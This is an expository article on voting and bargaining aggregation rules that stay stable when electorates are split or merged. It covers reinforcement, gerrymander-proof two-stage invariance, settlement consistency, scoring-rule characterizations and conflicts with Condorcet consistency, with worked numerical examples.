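# Value aggregation rules that stay stable when groups are split or merged

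## What does it mean for a rule to be stable when groups split or merge?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the preferences or utilities of many individuals into one choice, ranking or utility function. Majority voting is one such rule, and choosing the option with the highest total utility is another. People often apply these rules in two steps. For example, districts elect representatives who then vote in a parliament, and a firm's owners agree on a position before the firm bargains with anyone else. AI systems that act for people could also work in one step or two. A single system could combine the values of a whole population, or several systems could each represent a subgroup and then vote or negotiate. In a broad sense, a rule is stable if regrouping the people does not change the outcome.

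The result of majority rule can change when voters are split into groups, even if nobody changes their vote. Suppose nine voters in three districts of three choose between options A and B. In each of the first two districts, two people vote for A and one for B (AAB, AAB), and in the third, all three vote for B (BBB). An AI system that counts all nine ballots picks B, by 5 to 4. If each district instead sends a delegate who votes as most of the district did, A wins by 2 to 1. If the same ballots are divided into AAA, ABB and BBB, the delegates choose B by 2 to 1.

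*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar case with three counties and works out how small a winning minority can be. With two tiers, a side can win with about a quarter of the voters, made up of half the people in half the counties. More tiers shrink the fraction further. If voters are in groups of three, and those groups are themselves grouped in threes at every tier, about n^0.63 of n voters can be enough to win, so 8 people can outvote the other 19 in an electorate of 27.

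### Preferences, rules and bargaining problems

Ordinal preferences rank the options, possibly with ties. Expected-utility preferences also rank lotteries over the options. A utility function u gives each option a number, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher average u. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, so u and 2u + 5 represent the same preferences. Expected-utility preferences therefore don't determine whether Ann's gain from an option outweighs Bob's loss.

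A rule that applies to districts as well as whole populations must produce a result for every finite group. Here N is a group, x_N is the list of its members' votes or preferences, and f(x_N) is the result. Depending on the model, f returns a single option, a set of tied winners, or a complete ranking.

A bargaining problem also specifies what happens if the parties fail to agree. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, follows John Nash's 1950 framework and represents a bargaining problem as a pair (S, d). S is the set of feasible payoffs, where each point lists the parties' utilities from some agreement or lottery over agreements. The disagreement point d lists what each party gets if bargaining fails. Unless everyone agrees, the outcome is d, and the model doesn't allow side deals within a subgroup. Choosing d can take judgement. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling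 evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that it might be the result of everyone pursuing their own utility, or a "threat point" at which the parties act to improve the bargain that follows.

A bargaining solution F is an aggregation rule that selects one point of S for each of these problems. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which each party gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

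### Reinforcement and two-stage invariance

Reinforcement concerns groups that already agree. If two separate groups share some winning options, exactly those shared options should win when the groups are combined. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) gives the formal version, which goes back to work by Peyton Young in the 1970s. For profiles P and P′ of two electorates with no voter in common,

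$$f(P+P') = f(P)\cap f(P') \quad\text{whenever}\quad f(P)\cap f(P')\neq\emptyset .$$

Instant runoff voting fails this condition. The option with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to their next choices, until one option has a majority. For example, one district might have 13 voters, of whom six put A first, four put B first, and three put C first with B second. C drops out and B beats A by 7 to 6. In another district of 13, the roles of A and C are reversed, and B beats C by 7 to 6. But when all 26 ballots are counted together, A and C have 9 first places each and B has 8, so B drops out first. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) shows that when an option wins both parts of a three-way contest but loses the full count, the parts must have eliminated different options first. The paradox cannot arise if an option has a majority of first places in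 the full electorate.

Majority rule on two options satisfies reinforcement. A is among the winners exactly when its margin, the number of votes for A minus the number for B, is zero or more, and the margins of two groups add up when the groups join. If A is among the winners in both groups, the combined margin is therefore zero or more, and B ties with A only if it tied in both. In the nine-voter example, the first two districts each choose A, and together they choose A by 4 to 2. The third district has no winner in common with them, so the condition does not apply to the final merger and B can win it.

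Two-stage invariance does apply there. It requires that aggregating each group, and then aggregating the group results weighted by size, gives the same result as aggregating everyone at once. Chambers, who calls the property representative consistency, describes it in *Consistent representative democracy* (2008) as immunity to gerrymandering, the drawing of district borders to influence elections. Chambers (2005), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, writes it as

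$$f(x_N)=f\big(f(x_{N_1})^{N_1},\dots,f(x_{N_K})^{N_K}\big)$$

for every way of dividing N into districts N₁ to N_K. The superscripts mean that every member of a district now counts as having voted for the district's result. Applied to the nine voters, this turns AAB, AAB, BBB into AAA, AAA, BBB, and A wins by 6 to 3 where the direct count gave B. Majority rule therefore meets reinforcement and fails two-stage invariance.

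For rules that respect unanimity, Chambers points out that it is enough to test one group at a time, replacing that group's ballots with its verdict and leaving all other ballots unchanged. In the example, a single replacement already reverses the result, since changing the first AAB to AAA gives A five of the nine votes. The converse holds for rules that respect unanimity and always name a single winner. If two groups both choose a, two-stage invariance lets us rewrite every ballot in both groups as a vote for a, so by unanimity the combined group must also choose a.

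Averaging can meet this demand. Suppose each district reports the share of its people who favour A, and the second stage takes the average weighted by size. The shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 0, so the average is 4/9, the same as in a direct count. The output is now a number instead of A or B, and Chambers interprets it as the make-up of a governing body or as the odds in a lottery. But Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, proves that when there are four or more options, no rule that must return a ranking can combine two-stage invariance with a basic efficiency condition and equal treatment of voters and of options.

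When districts differ in size, the outcome can depend on how their votes are weighted. Bartholdi and colleagues mention an electorate of 1,000 with two districts of one person each and a third of 998. With one vote per district, the two lone residents can outvote everyone else. If votes are weighted by district size, the large district decides. Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that a representative's weight should be the square root of the population represented, arguing that this gives individuals equal voting power. Two-stage invariance uses weights proportional to size, and unequal districts do not cause its failure in the nine-voter example.

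### Settlement consistency

In bargaining, a group can also split when some parties take their agreed payoffs and leave. Settlement consistency requires that the same rule, applied to the remaining parties, gives them the payoffs they were already assigned. Let F be the rule, T the set of feasible payoffs for a group Q, and x = F(T) the solution, with disagreement payoffs at zero. For a subgroup P, let S be the slice of T that remains when everyone outside P keeps their payoff in x. Settlement consistency then requires F(S) = x_P, where x_P is the part of x that belongs to P.

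Suppose three parties divide 12 units of a good, and each party's utility is the amount it receives. Equal division gives them 4 each. If one party leaves with its 4, the other two divide the remaining 8 and still get 4 each. A rule that gives a senior party half and splits the rest equally among the others yields 6, 3 and 3. But if a junior party leaves with its 3, the same rule divides the remaining 9 into 4.5 and 4.5.

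John Harsanyi used the two-party version in 1959. As Lensberg reconstructs his argument, a party will reject a proposed agreement if it sees that the accepted theory of two-party bargaining would give it more at another party's expense, so the proposal cannot be the outcome. Lensberg sees no reason why a dissatisfied party should challenge only one other at a time, and extends the condition to subgroups of every size, calling this multilateral stability.

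The literature also calls this property just "consistency", which is easy to confuse with Chambers's representative consistency. Under two-stage invariance, a group's verdict replaces its members' votes and the members all remain in the process, whereas under settlement consistency nobody acts as a bloc and the parties who have settled leave with their payoffs fixed.

### Copies of people and copies of options

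Replication means replacing one party with several parties that have the same interests. In the mildest version, every voter is copied the same number of times. Chambers calls a rule replication invariant if this never changes the outcome, so that only the proportions of the vote matter. Doubling the nine ballots turns 5 to 4 into 10 to 8, and B still wins. Any rule that respects unanimity and ignores voters' names has this property if it satisfies two-stage invariance. If each copy of the electorate is treated as a district, all the districts have the same outcome, and unanimity makes that the overall outcome.

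Copying only one party is a harsher test. If three identical A voters replace one A voter among the nine, A wins 6 to 5, which is right if there really are two more people. It is less obvious that numbers should count in bargaining. Two parties who divide 12 units under the Nash solution get 6 each. If the first party is instead represented by two negotiators who each get the full benefit of whatever their side receives, the solution maximises x · x · (12 − x), where x is the first party's share, and that share rises to 8.

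Whether the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution resists replication depends on whether the copies share one payoff or divide it into separate portions. In the version that Ehud Kalai studied, they share one payoff, as in the calculation just given, and the solution leaves the first side with 6. Thomson and Lensberg (1989), in the chapter *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition*, credit Kalai with that invariance and with discovering that replication can generate every two-party Nash solution with unequal weights. Thomson (1986), in *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, instead lets the copies divide the side's payoff in any way they like. The 12 units then go to three claimants with identical prospects. Each gets 4 under either solution, so the side that split collects 8.

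A rule can satisfy reinforcement and still be affected by clones, or be immune to clones and fail reinforcement. Clones are near-identical options that voters rank next to each other. Suppose that B has a clone, B′, and that three of the five B voters now put B first while the other two put B′ first. If the option with the most first places wins, A now wins with four, even though the nine voters are the same as before. This rule still satisfies reinforcement, because first places add up across groups. *Split Cycle* (2020) presents a voting method that is immune to clones but fails reinforcement.

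### Profiting from a split or a merger

The demands so far are equalities or fixed relations between outcomes, whereas a strategic demand requires that nobody profit by regrouping. The clearest setting is a claims problem, in which people's claims add up to more than the money available, as with creditors of a bankrupt firm. *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems* (Ju, 2003) defines a rule as non-manipulable via splitting if no one can benefit by dividing a claim among themselves and new agents, and as non-manipulable via merging if no group can benefit by pooling its claims under one member.

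Suppose two people each claim 2 units when only 2 are available. A rule that gives everyone an equal amount, up to the size of their claim, gives each person 1. If one of them instead registers two separate claims of 1, the rule gives 2/3 to each of the three claims, so that person gets 4/3 in total. A proportional rule gives that person 1 whether or not they split their claim.

*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) states the two conditions as opposite inequalities. One requires that a merged claim never receive more than its parts would receive separately, and the other requires that it never receive less. A rule can satisfy one and violate the other. In Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox, people can get less by bargaining as one party than by bargaining separately.

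In voting, the corresponding worry is false-name manipulation, where someone gains by taking part under several identities. Majority rule does not prevent this by itself, since an A voter among the nine could swing the result to A by casting three ballots. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) mentions a class of rules that are immune in one weaker sense because they depend only on which ballots occur, not how often. But such a rule gives a view held by one person the same weight as a view held by a million. For two options, one rule of this kind picks the option that all voters prefer and declares a tie whenever they disagree. Mori shows that it satisfies two-stage invariance, since a district that disagrees reports a tie and the whole electorate then ties as well. The nine voters disagree, so they would get a tie under every map.

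### Should the outcome depend on the borders?

The usual argument for stability is that borders are often arbitrary or, worse, drawn by someone with a stake in the result. Mori notes that in a two-party system with winner-take-all districts, gerrymandering can nearly double a party's representation. Under a rule with two-stage invariance, no one could gain by moving a border. The same argument applies to AI representatives if chance or the system's developer has determined which people share a system.

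Lensberg justifies settlement consistency by fairness rather than resistance to manipulation. Separate public bodies, such as electricity companies and universities, may each divide costs and benefits fairly among their own clients, but these local decisions can fit an overall standard of fairness only if settlement consistency holds. Otherwise, an allocation could be fair for everyone together but unfair for the clients of one body. Thomson (2012) disputes this reading in *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*. He rejects the fairness arguments others had given for the principle and derives it instead from a little efficiency plus solidarity, the idea that a change in population should not help some of those who remain and hurt others.

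*Split Cycle* challenges reinforcement by asking why a method with the full information in the combined ballots should be bound by what it would have chosen from each part alone. This objection is strong when the combined ballots reveal a pattern that neither part contains, but weaker when voters are trying to discover a fact. If the voters' errors are independent, the likelihood of the combined ballots is the product of the likelihoods of the two parts, so an answer that maximises both likelihoods also maximises their product.

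Finally, some groups are meant to count as units. The member states of a federation may have joined on the understanding that each would have its own voice, and for them the delegates' 2 to 1 vote is the result that matters, not the 5 to 4 tally. Chambers grants that a winner-take-all district gets a representative who respects its "collective interest". A vote by districts also need not favour particular people. Bartholdi and colleagues call a voting rule equitable if, for any two voters, the whole electorate can be relabelled so that one takes the other's place and no result ever changes. Voting by districts of equal size is equitable in this sense, because one can swap voters within a district or swap entire districts. France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States all use variations of such rules.

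## Which voting rules keep a choice that two groups both made?

Voting rules that add up points, called scoring rules, satisfy reinforcement, and under a few standard conditions they are the only ones that do. A scoring rule gives s₁ points for each first place on a ballot, s₂ for each second place and so on, and elects the option with the highest total. Plurality rule gives 1 point for a first place and nothing for any other. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives m − 1 points for first place among m options, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last.

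Under a scoring rule, an option's total in a combined electorate is the sum of its totals in the two groups. An option with the highest total in both groups therefore has the highest combined total, and any option that trailed it in either group also trails it in the combined count. J. H. Smith in 1973 and Peyton Young in 1975 proved the converse for rules that take strict rankings and work for electorates of every finite size. Any such rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, continuity and reinforcement must be a scoring rule.

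Instant runoff voting falls outside this class because it recounts the ballots after each elimination. In the earlier example, the two districts of 13 voters, North and South, each elect B, but B drops out first when their ballots are counted together. Comparing rules requires complete rankings, so we give North 6 ballots ABC (A first, C last), 4 BAC and 3 CBA, and we give South 6 CBA, 4 BCA and 3 ABC. Four rules give the following results on these ballots.

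| Rule | North | South | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | B, 7 to 6 | B, 7 to 6 | A and C tie, B drops out first |
| Borda count (2, 1, 0 points) | B, with 17 to A's 16 | B, with 17 to C's 16 | B, with 34 to 22 each |
| Plurality (1, 0, 0 points) | A, with 6 to B's 4 | C, with 6 to B's 4 | A and C tie, with 9 to B's 8 |
| 5, 1, 0 points | A, with 34 to B's 29 | C, with 34 to B's 29 | B, with 58 to 49 each |

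Only instant runoff violates reinforcement here. Under plurality and the 5-1-0 rule, the two districts have no winner in common, so reinforcement does not restrict the combined result.

Some elimination rules preserve agreement about losers rather than winners. The Baldwin rule repeatedly removes the options with the lowest Borda score. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) notes that if two groups' bottom tiers share any options, exactly those options form the bottom tier of the combined electorate. This doesn't help much in choosing a winner, because two groups can agree on the winner and disagree about which option comes last.

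### The job of each condition

Anonymity means that only the number of voters casting each ballot matters. Without it, reinforcement permits a sort of dictatorship. For example, a rule could rank all possible voters in a fixed order and always choose the favourite of the highest-ranked voter taking part. If two groups get the same outcome, so does their union, because the highest-ranked voter in the union is also the highest-ranked in one of the groups.

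A neutral rule treats all options alike. *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (Myerson, 1995) gives an example of a rule that isn't neutral. Each voter names one of three options, and a vote is worth 1, √2 or √3 points depending on the option. Points still add up when groups merge, so the rule satisfies reinforcement. But the first two options can't tie for the win, because √2 isn't a ratio of whole numbers.

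Continuity guarantees that a large enough majority gets its way. If we copy one group enough times and then add another group, the winners should all come from the first group's winners. A rule that counts first places and uses second places only to break ties violates continuity. Suppose a million voters rank ABC and another million rank BCA. A and B tie on first places, and B wins because it has a million second places and A has none. If one more voter ranks A first, A wins, and the same would happen with a billion voters on each side.

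Without continuity, Smith and Young's conditions allow exactly the composite scoring rules. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) describes such a rule as a finite ordered list of score vectors, each applied only to options that all the previous vectors left tied. Continuity therefore affects little beyond tie-breaking, and there are good reasons to give it up. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) points out that a rule that must always name a single winner can't meet continuity in its usual form, because tie-breaking is not continuous.

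The theorem leaves a lot of freedom in the choice of points. The points need not decrease from first place to last, so a rule that rewards last places qualifies, as does one that gives no points and always declares a tie. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) surveys conditions that single out particular scoring rules. Young showed in 1974 that the Borda count is the only neutral rule with reinforcement that gives a lone voter their favourite and declares a complete tie whenever every head-to-head contest is tied. Plurality is the only anonymous and neutral rule with reinforcement under which deleting an option that every voter ranks below some other option never changes the outcome. None of these rules always elects the Condorcet winner, as Condorcet objected in 1785.

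### From adding ballots to counting points

The proof represents an election geometrically, and Merlin presents it for rules that rank all the options. For these rules, reinforcement applies to each pair of options. If A ranks at least as high as B in both groups, and strictly higher in one of them, then A ranks strictly higher in the combined group. If A and B tie in both groups, they also tie in the combined group.

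An anonymous rule ignores who cast each ballot, so we can write an electorate as a list of how many voters submitted each ranking. Three options have six possible rankings. If we list the counts in the order ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA, North is (6, 0, 4, 0, 0, 3) and South is (3, 0, 0, 4, 0, 6). Merging the districts adds the lists and gives (9, 0, 4, 4, 0, 9).

Reinforcement implies that copying an entire electorate doesn't change the result, so only the proportions matter and the counts can be fractions. The counts can also be negative, because adding or removing a set of six voters, one for each possible ranking, doesn't change the result either. Such a set treats A, B and C identically, so all three must tie.

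The next step shows that the comparison of A with B depends only on the differences dᵢ, where dᵢ is the number of ballots with A in rank i minus the number with B there. If every dᵢ is zero, the electorate can be built from small blocks in which A and B must tie. One such block contains the ballots ACB and BCA, which trade places if we swap the names A and B. Another contains ABC, BCA and CAB, in which each option holds each rank once. Since A and B tie in every block, reinforcement makes them tie overall. The rule must therefore rank A and B the same way in any two electorates with the same differences.

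Now consider all the lists of differences for which A ranks above B. If two electorates put A above B, so does every mixture of them, which means that this region is convex: the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region where B ranks above A is its mirror image, and the two do not overlap. A standard theorem says that a flat surface can separate two such regions. The surface has an equation with coefficients s₁ to s_m, and A ranks above B wherever

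$$\sum_i s_i d_i=\sum_i s_i a_i-\sum_i s_i b_i>0,$$

where aᵢ and bᵢ count how often A and B appear in rank i. The two sums on the right are point totals, and the coefficients are the points. By neutrality, the same points work for every pair of options.

The remaining electorates lie exactly on the surface, where the totals are equal, and continuity forces a tie there. Without continuity, we can repeat the argument inside the surface to obtain a second set of points to break the tie, then perhaps a third, with at most m − 1 rounds in total. For two options, one round is enough, and continuity adds nothing.

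Instant runoff fails because B's winning region is not convex. The region contains both North and South but not the point halfway between them.

Convexity alone does not require full reinforcement. According to Merlin, Donald Saari showed in 1991 that it is enough to require that when groups have exactly the same set of winners, any mixture of them has that set too. This weaker condition, together with anonymity and neutrality, allows scoring rules with thresholds. One such rule elects every option that scores above the average Borda total, and another drops an option only if some other option gets 10% more first places. Full reinforcement also requires that when one group has a tie and the other does not, the second group's choice settles the tie.

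### Ballots that are not rankings

Smith and Young assumed that a ballot is a ranking, which leaves out approval voting, where voters mark as many options as they like. Myerson describes two voters who rank three options the same way, one with utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 and the other with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. Under approval voting, the first might mark only the top option while the second marks the top two, a difference that their rankings don't show.

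The only assumption Myerson's theorem makes about ballots is that there are finitely many kinds. They could be rankings, sets of approved names or coloured cards. Neutrality now means that for every relabelling of the options, there is a matching relabelling of the ballots. If a rule satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and continuity (which Myerson calls the overwhelming-majority axiom), each kind of ballot must give a fixed number of points to each option, and the option with the highest total wins.

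Reinforcement also matters to people who must decide how to vote, so even a reader who doesn't care about districts may have a reason to want it. Under instant runoff, North's 13 ballots elect B if nobody else votes. But if South has already voted for B, adding the same 13 ballots makes B lose. B's campaign would not know whether to encourage turnout in North unless it knew how South was voting. Myerson proves that reinforcement excludes such reversals. Conversely, any rule that excludes them satisfies reinforcement, provided that all options tie when nobody votes.

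Dropping neutrality allows a wider class of rules, in which each ballot adds to or subtracts from a separate balance for every pair of options. An option wins if its balance against every other option is zero or more. In one of Myerson's examples, voters choose among four options by casting red, yellow or blue ballots. Option 2 ties or beats option 1 if there are at least twice as many blue ballots as red, option 3 ties or beats option 2 if there are at least twice as many red as yellow, and option 1 ties or beats option 3 if there are at least twice as many yellow as blue. When the three colours are equally common, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, and option 4 wins. Point totals can't form such a cycle, so the rule is not a scoring rule, although it satisfies reinforcement and continuity.

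In *Variable-population voting rules*, Pivato (2013) proves that exactly these balance rules satisfy reinforcement, whatever form the ballots take. Rules that also satisfy a form of neutrality are scoring rules, but their scores may come from any system whose elements can be added and compared. For example, scores can be pairs of numbers compared by the first number, with the second used only to break ties. Such scores cover the composite rules, so continuity is no longer needed.

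Range voting, in which each voter gives every option a number between 0 and 1, belongs to the same family. Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, singles it out by adding two conditions to the usual four: voters should be able to express as much as possible, and there should be no "minority overrides". Without the limits of 0 and 1, a single voter could decide any election by giving an option a large enough number. Even with the limits, the axioms don't ensure that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's.

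*Approval voting without ballot restrictions* examines when rich ballots reduce to simple ones. What it calls an endorsement rule translates each ballot, whatever its form, into a list of approved candidates and elects the candidate with the most approvals. Three conditions, including reinforcement, characterise these rules, and the framework doesn't assume anonymity. Plurality is an endorsement rule with one approval per ballot.

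### Shareholders who belong to both groups

In a company merger, the two groups of voters can overlap, since the same person may own shares in both firms. *Corporate Voting* (Miller 2017) studies a resolution that the shareholders of both firms vote on, such as whether to approve the merger. The merger axiom requires that if both firms reach the same result, the shareholders of the combined firm reach it too, whatever the exchange ratio between old and new shares.

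Miller combines this with anonymity, neutrality and share monotonicity. Share monotonicity requires that a resolution that passes or ties must pass after a supporter acquires shares from someone who does not support it. The only rule that meets all four conditions is majority rule with one vote per share.

Giving large shareholders less than proportional power breaks the merger axiom. Suppose each person's votes equal the square root of their shares. Two supporters of a resolution each own 4 shares in both firms, and in each firm a different opponent owns 9. The resolution passes in both firms by 4 votes to 3. If the firms merge share for share, each supporter has 8 shares and about 2.83 votes, while the two opponents still have 3 votes each. The resolution then fails by 6 votes to about 5.66. With one vote per share, the opponents win by 9 to 8 in each firm and by 18 to 16 after the merger.

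Supermajority rules keep a choice that two groups both made. If two-thirds of the voting shares in each firm support a resolution, so do two-thirds in the combined firm. Such a rule favours the status quo and therefore violates neutrality. A quorum can make the merged group's result differ from the one both groups reached. Suppose a vote is indecisive unless more than half the shares take part. In one firm, 40% vote yes and the rest abstain. In another of equal size, everyone votes and the result is a tie. Both votes are indecisive, but after a merger 70% of shares take part and the resolution passes by 45% to 25%.

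### Committees

When voters elect several people at once, reinforcement applies to whole committees. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2016), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, consider voters who rank individual candidates. Committee scoring rules give each committee points on each ballot based on the set of ranks its members hold. They are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, continuity, reinforcement and committee dominance. Committee dominance requires committee X to do at least as well as committee Y if every voter can pair the members of X with those of Y so that each member of X ranks at least as high as their partner.

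Young's proof does not carry over directly to committees. With single options, some relabelling turns any pair into any other pair. But no relabelling of candidates turns the committees {A, B} and {A, C}, which share a member, into {A, B} and {C, D}, which don't, so neutrality rules out less. To solve this, Skowron and colleagues first study comparisons that can go in circles and show that these too must come from adding points. They then add the requirement of a consistent ranking.

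Lackner and Skowron (2021) offered a similar theorem for approval ballots in *Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules*. In *Refined Characterizations of Approval-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, Dong and Lederer (2023) found a gap in the proof, which constructs a ranking of committees but never shows that the ranking is transitive. The theorem also needs a technical condition that excludes ordinary approval voting.

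Dong and Lederer instead characterise two large families of rules. The first, Thiele rules, score a committee by how many of its members each voter approves. Proportional approval voting, for example, gives 1 point for the first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, so a large bloc gains less from each additional seat. Thiele rules are exactly the rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, continuity, reinforcement and the requirement that a winning committee keep winning if voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it. Rules in the second family add up separate scores for the candidates but can weight each ballot by the number of names it contains.

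A candidate can still win a seat in both groups and lose it when they merge. Suppose two districts of eight voters each elect a committee of two, and each voter approves one candidate. In the first district, B gets 5 votes, A gets 2 and C gets 1, so B and A win. In the second, C gets 5, A gets 2 and B gets 1, so C and A win. When the districts merge and elect a single committee of two, B and C have 6 votes each and A has 4, so A loses the seat. Proportional approval voting gives the same results. This does not violate reinforcement, because the two districts chose different committees.

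How often a rule breaks such a condition also matters. Merlin asks whether a failure in only 1% of cases should count against a rule. *Properties of Egalitarian Sequences of Committees* (Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik, 2025) tests a related condition, called sub-consistency, on pairs of elections that are based on real data and have a common winner. Three of the six rules studied fail the condition in theory, but even the worst of these, a greedy shortcut, met it in 96.7% of the pairs. That is reassuring for someone choosing a practical method, but less so if the people who draw the groups can look for the exceptions.

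### Groups that disagree

When two groups choose different winners, reinforcement does not restrict the combined outcome. Under the 5-1-0 rule, North chooses A, South chooses C, and all 26 voters together choose B. Under plurality, the districts also choose A and C, but the combined vote is a tie between A and C. Both rules satisfy reinforcement. If each district had sent a delegate to vote for its winner, B would have received no votes. The Borda count can also give a different result when district decisions replace individual ballots.

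Under a scoring rule, an option that wins every district also wins the combined count, so a losing option cannot win every district, wherever the borders are drawn. A losing option can still win most districts, as A did in the nine-voter example. Under instant runoff, a losing option can win every district, as B did when it won both North and South but lost the combined count.

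## Can such a rule also elect every majority winner?

With three or more options, no rule that picks winners can satisfy reinforcement and also elect every Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. An example with five voters shows the conflict for scoring rules. Suppose two voters rank ABC, one ranks BAC, one ranks BCA and one ranks CAB. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so every scoring rule gives them the same total, and A can't win alone.

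Scoring rules are the only rules with reinforcement that are also anonymous, neutral and continuous. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule with reinforcement elects every majority winner, even if it lacks some of those other properties.

### A proof with eleven voters

Group 1 has two voters each for ABC, BCA and CAB. Group 2 has three voters for ACB and two for CAB. The head-to-head votes are as follows.

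| Contest | Group 1 | Group 2 | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 to 2 | 5 to 0 | 9 to 2 |
| B against C | 4 to 2 | 0 to 5 | 4 to 7 |
| C against A | 4 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 6 to 5 |

In Group 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three options are symmetric in this cycle, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie. In Group 2, A is the Condorcet winner, so A is the only winner the groups share, and reinforcement requires A to win among all eleven voters. But in the combined group, C beats A 6 to 5 and B 7 to 4, so C is the Condorcet winner.

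The proof does not need anonymity or neutrality. Group 1 must have at least one winner, and if only B or C wins, we can relabel the options in Group 2 so that this winner takes A's place. The proof also needs only half of reinforcement, namely that an option that wins in both groups is still among the winners when the groups merge.

*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* looks for the smallest number of voters for which the conflict must arise. Keyvan Kardel found a nine-voter proof, which drops one ACB voter and one CAB voter from Group 2. A computer search lowered the number to eight, but the only proof a person can follow also assumes anonymity. Seven voters are not enough, because an artificial rule that favours some options over others meets both demands with up to seven voters. If the rule must also be anonymous and neutral, the conflict arises with five voters.

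The disagreement is about how to treat Group 1. Under a scoring rule, its six ballots give every option the same number of points, so adding them to another electorate doesn't change the result. In head-to-head votes, however, four of the six voters prefer C to A, which is enough to overturn A's one-vote lead in Group 2. Someone who thinks a cycle should cancel out will favor reinforcement. But if A is elected, a majority of the eleven voters would vote to replace A with C.

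### Ranking all the options

John Kemeny's 1959 rule avoids the conflict by choosing a ranking instead of a winner. It scores each possible ranking by going through every pair of options, adding 1 for each voter who orders the pair the same way and subtracting 1 for each voter who doesn't. The ranking with the highest total is chosen. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because moving it to the top of any ranking that places it lower raises the total.

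These totals add up when groups merge, so the rule satisfies reinforcement for rankings. In the eleven-voter example, ABC, BCA and CAB tie in Group 1 with 2 points each. ACB wins Group 2 with 11 points, ahead of CAB with 9. When the groups merge, CAB has 2 + 9 = 11 points and ACB has −2 + 11 = 9, so CAB wins. Each group has a winning ranking with A at the top, but they share no winning ranking, so reinforcement for rankings doesn't apply.

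Kemeny's rule works well when people need the full order, but a winner that two groups share can lose when the groups merge. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) contrasts it with scoring rules, which satisfy reinforcement for both winners and rankings, but also places them all in one family. In this family, each voter gives points to pairs of options, and the points can depend on where the two options stand on the ballot. Kemeny's rule uses only the order of the two options.

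The Borda count and Kemeny's rule can rank options in opposite orders. Suppose three voters rank ABCD, two rank BCDA and two rank CDAB. The Borda count's top three are C, B and A, in that order, with 13, 12 and 11 points. Kemeny's rule orders them A, B, C, because A beats B and B beats C by 5 to 2, while C beats A by only 4 to 3.

Kemeny's rule has practical drawbacks too. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large input. Lederer, in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, points to an example in which one voter almost reverses the collective ranking by swapping two options at the bottom of a ballot.

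Lederer instead weakens reinforcement to quasi-reinforcement, which applies only when every ranking that wins in one group also wins in the other. The combined group must then choose exactly the first group's winning rankings. If either group has a single winning ranking, this is the same as full reinforcement. Instant runoff meets the weaker condition when it ranks options by how long they survive, and so does the Baldwin rule, which eliminates options by Borda score. The Baldwin rule also puts every Condorcet winner first, because a Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above average, so it is never eliminated. The Baldwin rule is also much easier to compute than Kemeny's rule.

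But quasi-reinforcement for rankings guarantees little about winners. In the earlier example with two districts of 13 voters, instant runoff ranks the options BAC in North and BCA in South. The rankings differ, so the condition doesn't apply, and B comes last in the combined count even though it wins both districts. Applying quasi-reinforcement directly to winners doesn't solve the problem either. Group 2's only winner, A, is among the three winners of Group 1, so the condition again requires A to win among all eleven voters.

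### Voters who do better by staying at home

Participation is a more modest requirement that concerns one new voter at a time. Nobody should get a better result by abstaining than by voting, and a violation is called the no-show paradox. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options, every rule that names a single winner and always elects the Condorcet winner violates participation. His proof used 25 voters. Later work reduced this to 12, the smallest number for which the result holds.

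One step of the argument shows how participation can conflict with electing the Condorcet winner. Suppose a rule elects X although Y beats X by 5 votes and loses to no other option by more than 1. Four more voters arrive who rank X first and Y second. Participation requires X to keep winning, because otherwise one of them would have done better by not voting. But Y now beats X by 1 vote and every other option by at least 3, so Y is the Condorcet winner. A rule that satisfies participation and always elects the Condorcet winner therefore could not have elected X before the four voters arrived. With four options, restrictions of this kind can rule out every possible winner.

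With three options, the maximin rule avoids this problem. It elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad, and Moulin showed that it satisfies participation if a fixed order breaks ties. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* proves that if a rule always elects the Condorcet winner, gives the same result when the electorate doubles and avoids the paradox, its winners must be among the maximin winners.

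Maximin preserves part of the guarantee with any number of options. If a new voter's favourite is already winning, the new ballot improves each of the favourite's margins by one vote and improves any other option's worst margin by at most one, so the favourite remains among the winners. A voter whose favourite is losing may still get a better result by not voting.

### Clones and composition consistency

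Reinforcement also conflicts with a requirement about clones, which are near-identical options. Under independence of clones, adding or removing a clone must not change whether its family of clones wins, or whether any option outside the family wins. Composition consistency also restricts which member of the family wins, because the rule must first choose among families as if each were one option and then choose within the winning family by the same method.

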